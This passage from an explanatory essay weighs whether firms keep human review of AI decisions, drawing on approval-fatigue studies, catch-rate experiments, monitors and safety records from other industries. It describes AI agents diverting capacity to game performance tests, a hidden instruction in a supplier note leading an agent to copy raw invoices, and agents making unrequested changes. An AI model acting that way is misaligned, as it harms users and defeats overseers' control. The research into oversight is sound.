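But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a person to approve every decision. They think requiring approval would remove so much of the benefit of automation that the reviewer would become a rubber stamp or the firm would be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". On this point they agree with Hendrycks and with Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor instead trust other controls, including regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic shut-offs, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse.

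An insurer that replaced its claims handlers' approvals with a 2% audit and a cap on automatic payments would fit the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* well, but it would also have loosened its review considerably. The paper therefore gives stronger reasons to expect that firms will keep some control over AI than that they will keep the person who now reads each file.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies in many industries have raced to cut safety. They think this happens when firms can pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and that it stops when regulation makes firms bear those costs. Their main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan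 and Kapoor believe safety helped cause commercial success.

The example covers only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), and a regulator took away Cruise's licence. It shows that unsafe AI can be bad business where the authorities can stop a company from operating, but it is weaker evidence about a market where customers are the only check.

Their contrasting example is social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can fairly easily connect the crash to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular social harm, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on such algorithms. A wrongly refused insurance claim falls between these cases, because the customer knows which company made the decision but may not know that it was wrong.

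Research on workplace safety gives some support to the idea that careful firms can survive competition. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right*, studies in the United States and Canada found no evidence that protecting workers makes firms less competitive. However, a firm can often see an injury to its own employee much more easily than harm to a stranger.

### Slow adoption

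Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to make full use of AI. They compare it to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after the first central power station to produce clear productivity gains, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and each industry has to learn separately how to use AI. Where mistakes are serious, a firm cannot let the system make thousands of them and learn from the results. This is one reason self-driving cars took over two decades to develop.

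In 2025, they had not seen rapid adoption of AI for tasks with serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. Adoption has since grown, but the Census finding that most firms with AI use it only to assist their staff fits the expectation of gradual change.

Slow adoption gives firms and regulators time to learn from early failures, and it gives a firm more cases for estimating *p*, the error rate. But it does not give the firm a reason to keep review once the system is running. For example, an insurer might spend five years preparing to automate its claims desk and then dismiss the handlers in a month.

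In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do, but their emphasis has shifted. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In the 2026 essay, they and Bommasani call for "dramatic institutional change", expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They also make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing risk.

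None of the essay's four main theses is about whether a deployer has reason to review AI output. Kapoor and colleagues do criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. That criticism makes it hard to defend a review step just because a firm has always had one.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, the remaining errors will be concentrated in work where customers also find mistakes hard to spot. Reputation would then give the least protection where human review was most useful.

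### Prices and shared losses

Reputation depends on people noticing a failure, but prices might restrain AI systems even if nobody does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, examines this possibility with a model of AI agents that divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. The model does not include human review, so it applies to the insurer's decision only by analogy.

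Each firm in the model has an agent that divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, while the owner values only profit. The owner cannot directly control how the agent uses its capacity. If the agent diverts any capacity, it continues until

m × Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

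The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the gain in the agent's score. Π_a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, *m* is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after any economy-wide loss, and *b* is the capacity already diverted. The constant ψ measures how much the agent values the score, and *b₀* affects how quickly the reward from further diversion falls.

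When agents across the economy divert more capacity, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want to hire fewer of them and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcity both make the remaining useful AI more profitable. Since the agents partly pursue profit, this gives them more reason to do useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

The discipline weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Such a loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, *m* falls and useful work becomes less attractive, so agents divert more capacity, which raises the risk further. Pinter cites the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as an example of an agent's unauthorised actions affecting systems outside its own firm.

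This feedback can produce very different outcomes from the same starting conditions. If every agent expects the others to divert a lot of their capacity, they may all do so as a result. In one illustration, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents may end up diverting either about 3% of their capacity, which implies a roughly 14% chance of the loss, or about 87%, which implies a 99% chance.

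Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the modeled economy. Their central answers implied a single outcome, with fairly little diversion and little extra danger from the common risk. Pinter treats this exercise as exploratory, and the answers are weak evidence about how strong price discipline is.

An extension of the model comes closer to human review by letting owners pay for verification, which reduces their agents' incentive to divert capacity. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Spending more on verification therefore does not always make people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can, because it lowers the common risk without reducing useful production.

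Individual firms have too little reason to make that shift alone, because each treats the common risk as something it cannot affect. By analogy, an insurer would pay people to catch an agent that wasted the company's money. It would pay much less to prevent a failure that its agent made only slightly more likely and whose cost would fall on every firm.

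## The argument that much human review is not worth keeping

Dropping human review does harm only if the reviewers were preventing harm. Some researchers and security engineers think reviewers often prevent very little harm, because they miss most errors (a low *d*) or because the AI now makes too few errors for checking to be worthwhile (a low *p*). Where they are right, a firm that loosens review to keep up with its rivals is cutting waste, and its customers lose little.

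On the home insurer's original figures, a $4 review is worth its cost to society only if handlers catch at least 40% of the errors. The example assumed they catch 60%.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Experiments have found catch rates both above and below 40%. The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company report on a programming agent that can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

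Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the actions were unsafe. One group saw a prompt that briefly described the next action. The group with the fullest prompt saw the user's original instructions, the exact action, and a sentence on what that action would do when combined with the agent's earlier steps.

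In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or adding $12 of travel insurance to a trip, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

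*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid coding testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
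| Volunteers with the plain prompt | Unsafe agent actions | 45.0% |
| Volunteers with the fullest prompt | Unsafe agent actions | 75.8% |
| Non-specialists approving every action | Actions beyond the task | 59.6% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong ratings of mammograms | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong ratings of mammograms | 45.5% |

Differences in how often errors came up probably explain much of the range. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw an unsafe action in half of the requests, on average, and knew their job was to judge them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work. But they were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared them with.

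Yan's participants may have welcomed some of the extra actions. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not call for. Without that action, the share of extra actions they blocked rises from 59.6% to about 68%. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, so wrong suggestions reduced the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by three quarters. In practice, radiologists would soon stop trusting an AI product that was wrong 30% of the time.

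*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Because this is a share of the clinicians' errors, it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they caught. If the clinicians made few errors in total, 45.5% of them could still be a small number.

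The insurer's review would cost $4 per claim and prevent $1.36 of harm at a catch rate of 13.6%, or $7.58 at 75.8%. None of these experiments took place at a claims desk, so an insurer would have to measure its own catch rate.

### Whether AI now errs rarely enough

A low *p* can justify dropping review even if the reviewers are good, but *p* differs a great deal between systems that do the same job, so a company using one system might reasonably drop a check that a company using another should keep. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested several models on 72 scenarios in which outside content carried hidden instructions to steal data or commit fraud. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that with no additional safeguards the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks originally targeted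 an older Anthropic model, which may have affected the comparison.

Naito (2026) objects in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of failures can rise while the error rate falls. If the insurer's system halves its error rate to 1% while the number of claims triples to 300,000, errors rise from 2,000 a year to 3,000. Naito has in mind fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone may submit work and a single failure can do severe damage.

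For ordinary claims, the objection does not change the decision. Whether a review is worth $4 depends on the chance of an error in that claim, not on how many other claims there are. The total matters where errors compound, or where a society will tolerate only so many failures of a certain kind.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Reviewers also overturn correct answers. With the fullest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of the unsafe actions and 14% of the harmless ones. If only 2% of actions were unsafe, reviewers refusing at the same rates would stop 15 unsafe actions and 139 harmless ones out of 1,000 requests. People who saw so few unsafe requests would probably refuse a smaller share of both.

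*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In almost all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

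The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the pair with 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

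These experiments used AI from before mid-2023. Models have improved greatly since, so many more tasks must now be like the hotel reviews, where the person lowers accuracy. But accuracy counts every mistake equally. A handler who wrongly changes five small payments but correctly stops one fire-damaged house from passing as safe lowers the insurer's accuracy while preventing a great deal of harm.

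*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found the same weakness in public bodies. It surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can provide it. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches credible three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and detained more people as a result. There were exceptions, such as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

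Green argues that requiring a human reviewer gives government agencies false confidence in bad algorithms and lets them blame junior staff when something goes wrong. Rather than let algorithms decide alone, Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue means people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to the rule that an agent must ask before it runs a command or changes a file.

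Almost all the requests are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 is dangerous. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds with the fullest prompt. At that pace, a user would read for about nine hours to reach the dangerous request, which would cost about $370 at $40 an hour. That is a small price to stop a command that would delete a customer database, but a waste of money if the command would only overwrite a scratch file.

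Approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, notes that they show commands rather than the commands' effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Reading carefully therefore takes effort and rarely changes the user's answer, and the agent does nothing until the user clicks.

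Users who get many permission requests begin to approve them by reflex. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That could simply mean that the requests are safe, but Anthropic's testers also caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, down from about 17% early in a session.

Some users eventually turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 file reports, and in 80 of those 105 the user had let the agent approve its own actions. The reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often turning off the requests leads to one.

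*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that developers may train later models on these approvals. That training would reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans that a tired person accepts without reading.

### Limits on agents in place of approvals

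At security conferences in 2026, several speakers argued against asking a person to approve each action. Witts (2026) reports in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, called human approval too slow for many defences against attacks by AI agents. When a break-in takes thirty seconds, delay makes *c* in the decision rule very large. Delay adds less to *c* for an insurer settling a leak claim, which has more time.

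These engineers would limit what an agent can do in the first place. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports a call for task-specific permissions, monitoring, audit trails and human oversight of high-risk actions. One speaker quoted by SC Media called the principle "least agency", after the older rule of giving each computer user only the access they need. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes agents that must get a person's cryptographic signature before they transfer money, deploy code or open sensitive data.

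*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) combines bans with the kind of sorting by risk that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. The system blocks forbidden actions first, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It judges risk by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The insurer might bar its agent from changing a customer's bank details, let it pay claims under $300 by itself, and require it to ask a handler before refusing a claim.

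An automated check can take over many of the remaining decisions. When Anthropic ran its own check on the commands that its testers had seen, the check blocked 89% of them. The company had earlier reported that the check stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its staff. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose their mode and an AI model graded the harm.

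Nispel, an executive at the network supplier Extreme Networks, argues in the TechRadar article *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that agents should earn their freedom gradually, as junior engineers do. In the article's example of how this could go wrong, an agent repairs a network fault overnight and makes three other changes along the way. Its limits don't require it to flag these changes, so the person who reads the logs in the morning sees only that the fault is gone.

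Limits do not help much if they send the hard decisions back to the same tired person. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the people who approved every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. (Yan recruited some of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random.)

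In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions first. It correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved 46% of them. A firm that wants limits to work probably has to decide more cases in advance.

An agent can also do harm without breaking any single limit. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so each step is permitted. In tests, an automated monitor that tracked where a file's contents came from caught 89.2% of violations, including both this kind and simpler ones. When the monitor could block actions, it cut one agent's rate of unsafe outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

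Even Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier account, it said that the automated check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already read every request carefully.

### Whether better design can repair review

Mitchell and colleagues accept that reviewers of AI agents perform badly, but blame how companies design and organise the work. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and ask for approval at points that suit their own process. Mitchell and colleagues also write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because reviewers stop doing the work themselves and lose the skill to judge it.

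They think companies can fix both problems. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, or group related actions so that a person judges a finished piece of work. Deployers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. They could also give a rest or more training to reviewers who miss planted errors.

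The evidence that better design improves human review is fairly good. Hossain and colleagues cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2% by changing only what the reviewer saw. Most of the gain came from supplying more information, since a plain log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The further gain from arranging the facts better could be due to chance. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that people still pay attention to questions they can judge.

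Better design slows review. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the plain one. At $40 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per decision. The fullest prompt catches another 31% of unsafe actions, so it is worth the extra cost if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is above about 61 cents. This estimate leaves out the cost of stopping more harmless actions.

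There is less evidence that companies can restore lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies from research on automation and human attention, but do not test those remedies together on people who supervise agents. They also acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Showing reviewers fewer of a model's predictions may also improve human review. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reports a simulation of people working with a predictive model. In the simulation, hiding the model's weaker predictions helped when the person was the better judge, but showing all of them worked best when the model was better.

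Competition discourages many of these repairs because they cost money or slow the work down. An insurer trying to match a rival's instant settlements is unlikely to give its handlers smaller quotas and regular practice working without AI.

### Checks that miss the same errors

An automated check costs much less than a handler, but it may fail on the cases where the insurer needs it. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. In their model, a firm verifies work with a person or another AI system, whichever is cheaper, and the AI check gets cheaper as computing power grows. More work then counts as verified, but errors that both AI systems miss still pass, and the firm becomes overconfident.

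Suppose the insurer's system makes 1,000 errors and two automated checks each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second check catches 90 of the 100 errors that got past the first, leaving 10, or 1% of the original errors. If both checks misread the same photographs, the second catches none of the 100, and 10% remain. In that case, an insurer that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the remaining errors tenfold.

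Catalini and colleagues assume that errors overlap but do not measure how much. Others have found considerable overlap between the errors of different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had four options and each wrong answer was equally likely to be chosen, they would do so by chance a third of the time.

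An AI checker bought from another supplier may still make the same errors as the system it checks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

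People are not fully independent checkers either. Anthropic's automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six, or 5%, of those 116. Some commands were presumably hard to recognize as dangerous with either check. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

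A handler's value to the insurer depends on how many of the errors missed by the automated check the handler catches. If the check catches 90% of the system's errors, only 0.2% of claims are still wrong. A handler who catches 60% of those prevents 60 cents of harm per claim at a cost of $4, so human review is worth the money only where an error costs more than about $3,300. This fits the engineers' advice to save human attention for large or irreversible actions. But if the check tends to miss the same things as the system and catches only 30% of its errors, the handler prevents $4.20 of harm per claim and is still barely worth the cost.

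### Measuring the catch rate before and after

A firm can plant errors to estimate the catch rate, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the real misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

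The insurer can also rework a random sample of the claims that passed review. At a 60% catch rate, its handlers would correct 1,200 errors a year and miss 800. A 2% sample would turn up about 16 of the missed errors, too few to narrow the true catch rate beyond a range of about half to three quarters. A 10% sample would narrow the range to roughly 55% to 66%.

Suppose the insurer replaces its handlers with an automated check that costs 10 cents a claim, saving $3.90. If the check catches 50% of the errors, it prevents $5 of harm per claim, compared with $6 for the handlers. Society gains $2.90, even though the catch rate has fallen. If the check catches only 15%, it prevents $1.50, and society loses 60 cents. An insurer that bears half the harm profits in both cases, by $3.40 and $1.65, so outsiders can't infer from its support for the change that society benefits. They could judge whether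 the change was justified from the catch rates before and after.

The earlier measurement has to predate any loosening of review. If the insurer first raised quotas until handlers were reviewing in name only, it could truthfully report that review cost more than the harm it prevented, even though the same handlers had been worth their wages at the old quota.

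## How competition affected safety in other industries

Several industries have gone through a sharp rise in competition, and many of them kept records of injuries, crashes or deaths throughout. Economists have used those records to test whether firms take less care when they have more rivals or less money. Some found that firms do, while others found that safety stayed the same or improved. Much of the difference in results is due to what customers wanted, whether they could judge what they were buying, and how close the firms were to closing.

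### Vehicle emissions tests

Most American states that test cars for pollution do so through licensed private garages. The garages are reviewers with the power to fail a car, and drivers can choose which one to visit. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't win customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than the test.

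Each additional competing garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so each additional rival led garages to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect.

Busy streets differ from quiet ones in ways other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition shouldn't affect test results. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or an electricity company, and these did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Rivals also did not affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

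The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can cheat by wiping a car's stored fault codes, but the car then has to repeat several self-checks, which takes a lot of driving. The rules let a car built in 2000 or earlier take the test with two self-checks unfinished, and a newer car with only one, so this kind of cheating is easier with older cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had no visible effect on the newer ones. These results are hard to explain unless garages were cheating to keep customers.

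New garages responded most to competition. In a garage's first year, each nearby rival raised its pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established garages. Two in five new garages closed within a year, so many had little future business to protect. To catch cheating, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, at least one per garage, and revoked 66 licences.

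One extra rival accounts for only a little of the cheating, though. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. A stricter standard may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

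### Generic drug recalls

Patients can't tell whether a factory made their pills carefully. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) compared drug recalls with a measure of competition based on the US regulator's list of approved drugs. The study covered 939 recalls at 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018).

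The maker of a generic drug can't change what is in it but has a lot of freedom in how to make it. The rules require a firm to train its staff, for example, but don't specify how rigorously. Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that firms under pressure might hire less experienced people, service their machines less often or buy cheaper ingredients.

Ball and colleagues found that drugs facing more competition had more serious recalls, for faults that can kill or cause reversible harm, but fewer recalls for minor faults such as small labelling errors. Managers have little choice about serious recalls but a good deal about minor ones, so the researchers think competition both lowered manufacturing quality and tempted managers to overlook small problems. The study shows a correlation, and drugs with many makers may differ from others in ways that affect recalls. But if the researchers are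 right, a firm's record of minor faults can improve while its products get worse. An insurer that let its claims handlers decide which AI mistakes to log could end up with a similarly misleading record.

### Firms under financial pressure

Investors can also put pressure on a firm. Caskey and Ozel studied American companies whose earnings matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents (UCLA Anderson Review, *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*). These companies are the most likely to have strained to reach the forecast. Their employees' injury rate was about 12% higher than at other firms, Caskey and Ozel write in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual shops and factories (Metroforensics, 2017).

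Among companies that narrowly met their earnings forecasts, injuries were higher where managers cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where output per employee was higher. Higher output per employee resembles the effect of an insurer raising its claims handlers' quotas. But a busy year could cause both higher output and more injuries, so this pattern doesn't prove that managers traded safety for earnings.

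ISHN's *Study* (2017) reports that the link between investor pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, at firms with many government contracts, and in states where injuries did more to raise a firm's compensation costs. The decision rule predicts the last of these results, because the same pressure should do less damage where a firm pays for more of the harm (a higher *s*).

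Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was barely statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

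The link between profits and safety was strongest at the smaller airlines. In data from the 1980s, each extra percentage point of profit margin at these airlines was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut safety.

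Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and most accident-prone when their profits were close to target. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's findings, which suggest that airlines doing much worse should have been more dangerous. It fits Caskey and Ozel's findings well, because a manager is most tempted to make a small saving when it would be just enough to reach a target.

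McManus and Schaur (2014), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, explain why a failing firm might still take more risks. An injury costs a firm money for years afterwards, through higher insurance premiums, lost customers and less productive staff, but only if the firm is still in business. In their model, the expected cost of an injury today is

c ÷ (r + g + q)

where *c* is the yearly cost just after the injury, *r* is the interest rate, *g* is the rate at which the cost fades and *q* is the yearly risk that the firm closes. Suppose an injury costs $1,000 a year at first, the cost fades by 20% a year and the interest rate is 10%. A firm in no danger of closing expects to pay about $3,333 in total. With a 30% yearly risk of closing, it expects to pay half that. McManus and Schaur call such a firm judgment-proof, a term that usually describes someone too poor to pay the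 damages a court would award.

If the insurer that bears 80% of the harm paid its share on this schedule, a 30% risk of closing would cut *s* from 0.8 to 0.4. Review would then save the insurer $2.40 a claim instead of $4.80. Since review costs $4 a claim, the insurer would drop it even if no customer cared about speed.

### Import competition and injuries at work

McManus and Schaur tested their prediction on American factories as Chinese imports grew between 1996 and 2007. Imports in the average industry rose by 128% over five years. This increased the growth of injury rates by about 13 percentage points at the smallest tenth of plants and by 10 at the median plant, but had no significant effect at the largest. They estimate that the rise in imports added about half an injury a year per 100 workers on average, and about one at the smallest plants. Workers who fear for their jobs sometimes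 hide injuries, so the true effect may be greater.

Deng, Mao, Pu and Xu similarly found that Chinese imports raised injury rates at American manufacturers and reduced their investment in safety (summarised in Temple University, 2025). These effects were smaller where a firm's products differed clearly from its rivals', where a few firms dominated the industry, and where unions were strong.

Two recent studies of how often companies break the rules contradict each other. *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety* (Islam, Loriot and Rahman, 2025) found that firms facing intense competition broke workplace safety rules more often and paid higher penalties. Cuts in import tariffs, which expose a whole industry to foreign rivals, made the violations significantly worse. Pressure from stock analysts strengthened the effect of competition, and unions weakened it. The effect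 also depended on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by making a distinctive product.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, found that firms under more competitive pressure committed fewer violations and paid less in penalties. They used federal enforcement records on 8,427 American companies from 2000 to 2018, and measured competition by how closely a company's description of its products matched the changes in its rivals' descriptions. In the third of the sample with the least competition, 17% of companies had at least one violation in a given year, compared with 7.4% in the third with the most. That gap partly reflects differences in industry between the groups, but more competition was still associated with fewer violations after the researchers controlled for industry, size and profits. A typical increase in competition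 was associated with penalties about 30% lower. Violations also fell after 36 large tariff cuts, although the researchers are cautious about claiming that competition was the cause.

Differences in scope explain only part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues also counted pollution and fraud, and workplace safety made up only about 40% of their violations. But they found better safety practices, too, at firms under competitive pressure. The studies that count injuries mostly support Islam and colleagues, at least for small plants and for firms that compete on cost. Injuries measure safety more directly than penalties, which also depend on where inspectors look.

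Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for one part of the argument from reputation. After a violation, companies in competitive markets lost more sales growth, and their share prices fell further. Customers and employees can leave more easily when they have alternatives. But the data included only violations that had come to light, so the study can't show that competition deters firms from mistakes nobody will discover. A third study of tariff cuts, *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015), found that firms put more effort into social responsibility to attract customers. Chen and colleagues found less misconduct but no such increase in effort.

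Competition can also make an industry safer without making any firm more careful. Between 1991 and 2011, yearly injuries and illnesses in American manufacturing fell from 12.7 to 4.4 per 100 full-time workers. Lai, Lu and Ng (2019), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety of the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, attribute about 12% of the improvement to imports, partly because dangerous jobs moved abroad faster than safe ones. When the United States raised tariffs on Chinese tyres in 2009, some of the dangerous work apparently came back, and injury rates at American tyre plants rose compared with similar industries.

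This result is compatible with McManus and Schaur's. A struggling factory may become more dangerous while its industry becomes safer, because other factories have closed or stopped doing the most dangerous work. The same could happen with AI. If insurers under pressure handed their disputed claims to an outside contractor, their in-house error rates would fall, but customers would be no better protected.

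### Transport after deregulation

The US government stopped controlling prices and entry for airlines from 1978 and for railways and lorry firms from 1980. *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation* (Savage, 2004) lists the reasons people expected the resulting competition to damage safety. Dishonest firms could cheat their customers once and leave, as in Klein and Leffler's model. Inexperienced firms might underestimate the cost of crashes, and established firms near bankruptcy might save money on maintenance.

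Savage compared injuries among transport workers with those in manufacturing from 1973 to 2001 and found no sign that deregulation had affected injuries in trucking or aviation. Railway injury rates rose quickly during the 1970s, when much of the eastern network was bankrupt or close to it. They began to fall in 1980, and by the mid-1990s were the lowest of the industries Savage compared. Freedom to set prices and choose routes had restored the railways' finances, so they could afford to maintain their track and equipment again. New safety rules and simpler ways of running freight trains arrived at about the same time, and researchers disagree about how much each change contributed.

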